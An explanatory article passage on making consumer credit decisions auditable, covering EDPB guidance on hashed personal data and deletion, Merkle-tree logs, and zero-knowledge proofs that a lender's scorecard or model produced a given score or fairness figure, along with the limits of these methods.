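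Whether the leftover code is still personal data depends on what other information still exists. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (July 2026) that a salted or keyed hash of personal data is itself personal data. After the controller deletes the salt or key, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided that the salt was well chosen and hasn't leaked, and that the hash function remains unbroken. The EDPB is more confident about "perfectly hiding" commitments, a type of code that by itself reveals nothing about the data, however much computing power someone has. Once the controller has deleted the data and the secret that opens the commitment, the EDPB considers the commitment useless.

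In its guidelines, the EDPB advises against recording hashed personal data on a blockchain, because erasure is often difficult in practice, and suggests other tools if strong protection against changes isn't needed. It also rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for not complying. But it wrote the guidelines mainly for databases that many participants copy and control jointly, and chains that one organisation runs for itself are partly outside their scope. A lender that controls every copy of its tree can delete data more easily than participants in a public blockchain can, but it would still have to show that it needs the log and that the deletion works.

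The lender must also delete backup copies of the salts and any index that links application no. 1047 to a position in the tree. Someone who knows that the applicant applied at 10:42 could identify her from an exact time next to the code.

The answer is less clear if she saved the values and salts from her receipt, because she can then still recognise her code after the lender no longer can. The EU Court's 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* led the EDPB to draft guidelines under which the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The lender could therefore argue that the code had become anonymous in its hands. That seems right if the lender has no realistic way to get the salts back. However, the draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines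 on anonymisation*, 2026), and its wording may change.

The saved receipt would also help her in a later lawsuit, because in the United States she can still sue for years after the lender is allowed to delete her file. If she has the opened fields and the old root is still public, she can prove in 2030 what the lender recorded in 2026. A receipt with only the codes would be useless by then, because nobody could open them.

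Auditors may also want proof that a lender hasn't deleted records too early. In Crosby and Wallach's tree, each branch can carry information about its entries. A lender could mark every entry with the date until which it must be kept, and each branch would show the latest of those dates. If the lender removes a branch, it leaves the branch's code and date behind, so an auditor can check whether the date had passed. An auditor could use the same technique to get a list of every decision that an employee overrode, with proof that the list is complete.

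If the applicant's card limit was recorded incorrectly, the lender corrects it by adding a new entry with the right limit. It should normally keep the old entry too, because that is the evidence of why it refused her.

### Proving a score without showing the model

A receipt shows that the lender hasn't changed its record of the score, but not that the scorecard produced that score. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) discusses this problem for computerised decisions in general, including loan and credit card approvals. Kroll's talk *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes a log that anyone can check for evidence that all decisions followed the same policy. The log combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, so the policy can stay secret.

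A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the car loan, the lender would publish a salted code of scorecard 4.2 before using it. It would then prove that it knows a scorecard that matches the published code and gives 610 points for card use of 85%, three years of credit history, a joint income of $62,000 and no missed payments. The applicant would see the inputs, the score and the proof, but not the points for each input.

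To produce the proof, software turns the scorecard's calculation into a large set of equations. Many systems then encode the steps of the calculation in a polynomial, commit to it and test it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million points. If the software picks the point from about 10⁷⁶ numbers, a false calculation will almost certainly fail the test. The proof is short because the checker needs a few values rather than the whole calculation.

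This could expose the hidden 35-point deduction in the earlier postcode example. The committed scorecard would give 645 for the four inputs in the letter, so the lender couldn't prove a score of 610 without listing the postcode as an input. But the lender could still make the deduction in a separate program after the scorecard had run, so the proof has to cover every step from the inputs to the refusal.

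### Proving times on credit data

Researchers have tried such proofs on credit data, mostly with small models:

| System | What the lender proves | Model and data | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ExpProof* | it calculated an explanation by the agreed method | neural network with fewer than 700 weights; up to 23 factors per person | up to 1.5 minutes |
| *ZK-SR117* | the size of the gap between racial groups | formula with 4 factors; 32,768 mortgage applications | 32 proofs, under 4 seconds each |
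| *ZKBoost* | it trained the model as stated | 100 decision trees; about 30,000 credit card customers | 22 to 38 minutes |

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that comes closest to meeting an applicant's needs. It uses LIME, a popular method that invents applicants similar to the real one, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula's largest weights serve as the explanation. A lender could cheat by trying different sets of invented applicants until it got a harmless explanation. The system prevents this by having the lender and the applicant each supply part of the random number that determines the set.

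Checking an explanation took at most 0.12 seconds and the proof was at most 13 kilobytes, so an applicant could check one on a phone if someone wrote the software. At 1.5 minutes per proof, about three 64-processor servers like the one used in the tests could produce a million proofs a year. A more elaborate version of LIME, which first looks for the nearest invented applicant with the opposite result, took almost five minutes to prove. But the proof shows only that the lender ran LIME correctly. LIME approximates the model, so the main factors it lists may differ from the true reasons for a refusal.

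In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) present a system designed for bank supervisors. Using data on real US mortgage applications from 2022, they proved the size of the difference between a model's results for white and nonwhite applicants without revealing individual records. Their figure was within 0.3 percentage points of the true one. They acknowledge a serious gap in their tests, where nothing fixed the pool of applications in advance, so a bank could have removed awkward cases before sampling began. They propose that banks commit to the pool when they file regular reports to regulators. Their software also couldn't handle gradient-boosted trees, a common type of credit model.

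*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026), written partly by JPMorgan researchers, gives lenders a way to prove how they trained such a model. But the lender and the checker have to exchange 61 gigabytes of data, and only that checker can rely on the result. The method might suit a regulator, but an applicant couldn't use it on a phone.

Proofs about fairness can cover much larger models when the software works with summary statistics instead of rerunning each case. According to Uddin and colleagues, *FairZK* (2025) reached tens of millions of parameters this way. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that proofs for the largest AI models would take far too much time and computing power, and that none of the four vendors it reviewed offered them. A lender that used a large language model to read payslips could prove how its scorecard used the income figure, but not that the language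 model had read the figure correctly.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running the model in a protected part of a processor, which signs a statement identifying the model it loaded and the result it produced. The statement then goes into a Merkle-tree log. Uddin and colleagues point out that this method is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof but requires trusting the processor's manufacturer, and that researchers have broken such protections before.

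An EU lender whose scorecard has four characteristics may need neither method. An authority can already demand the scorecard, compare it with the published code and add up the points itself. Zero-knowledge proofs would help most where nobody independent has that access, or where an authority has too many complaints to check each one.

### False entries, missing entries and unfair models

A record can pass all these checks even if it was wrong from the start. In the earlier example of the wrong card limit, the lender would commit to 85%, log it and prove that 85% led to 610 points. Crosby and Wallach accept that whoever writes to a log can fill it with garbage. Uddin and colleagues ran into a similar error when the software treated a placeholder code in the mortgage data as a real number, which distorted their fairness figure. They noticed because the error also disrupted the proofs, but a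 less extreme value might have gone unnoticed. The applicant is more likely than any auditor to catch the wrong limit, if the lender shows her that field.

A lender can also leave decisions out. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but no hash tree can reveal a refusal that the lender never entered. If the law required lenders to give every applicant a receipt, an applicant who didn't get one might notice. Auditors could also compare the log with a credit bureau's list of the lender's requests for credit reports, since a lender usually orders a report before it decides. That would still miss people whom the lender turned away before ordering one.

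A lender that issues many receipts that don't match its log will probably be caught, even if few applicants check. If 1% of applicants check at random and the lender issues 500 false receipts, the chance that nobody notices is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. With a single false receipt, the chance is 99%. A lender could therefore expect to get away with cheating one applicant, unless that applicant complains.

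Finally, a correct calculation can be unfair. A scorecard that openly subtracts 35 points from everyone in a poor district would pass every test, because the lender applies it consistently and reports the results truthfully. Yadav and colleagues also warn that a lender could train a biased model to give innocent-looking explanations, which their proofs would confirm. A proof of training like that of Melissaris and colleagues could rule this out if the lender had to use a standard training method, but it wouldn't detect bias in the data, such as past decisions in which the lender's employees treated women more harshly than men.
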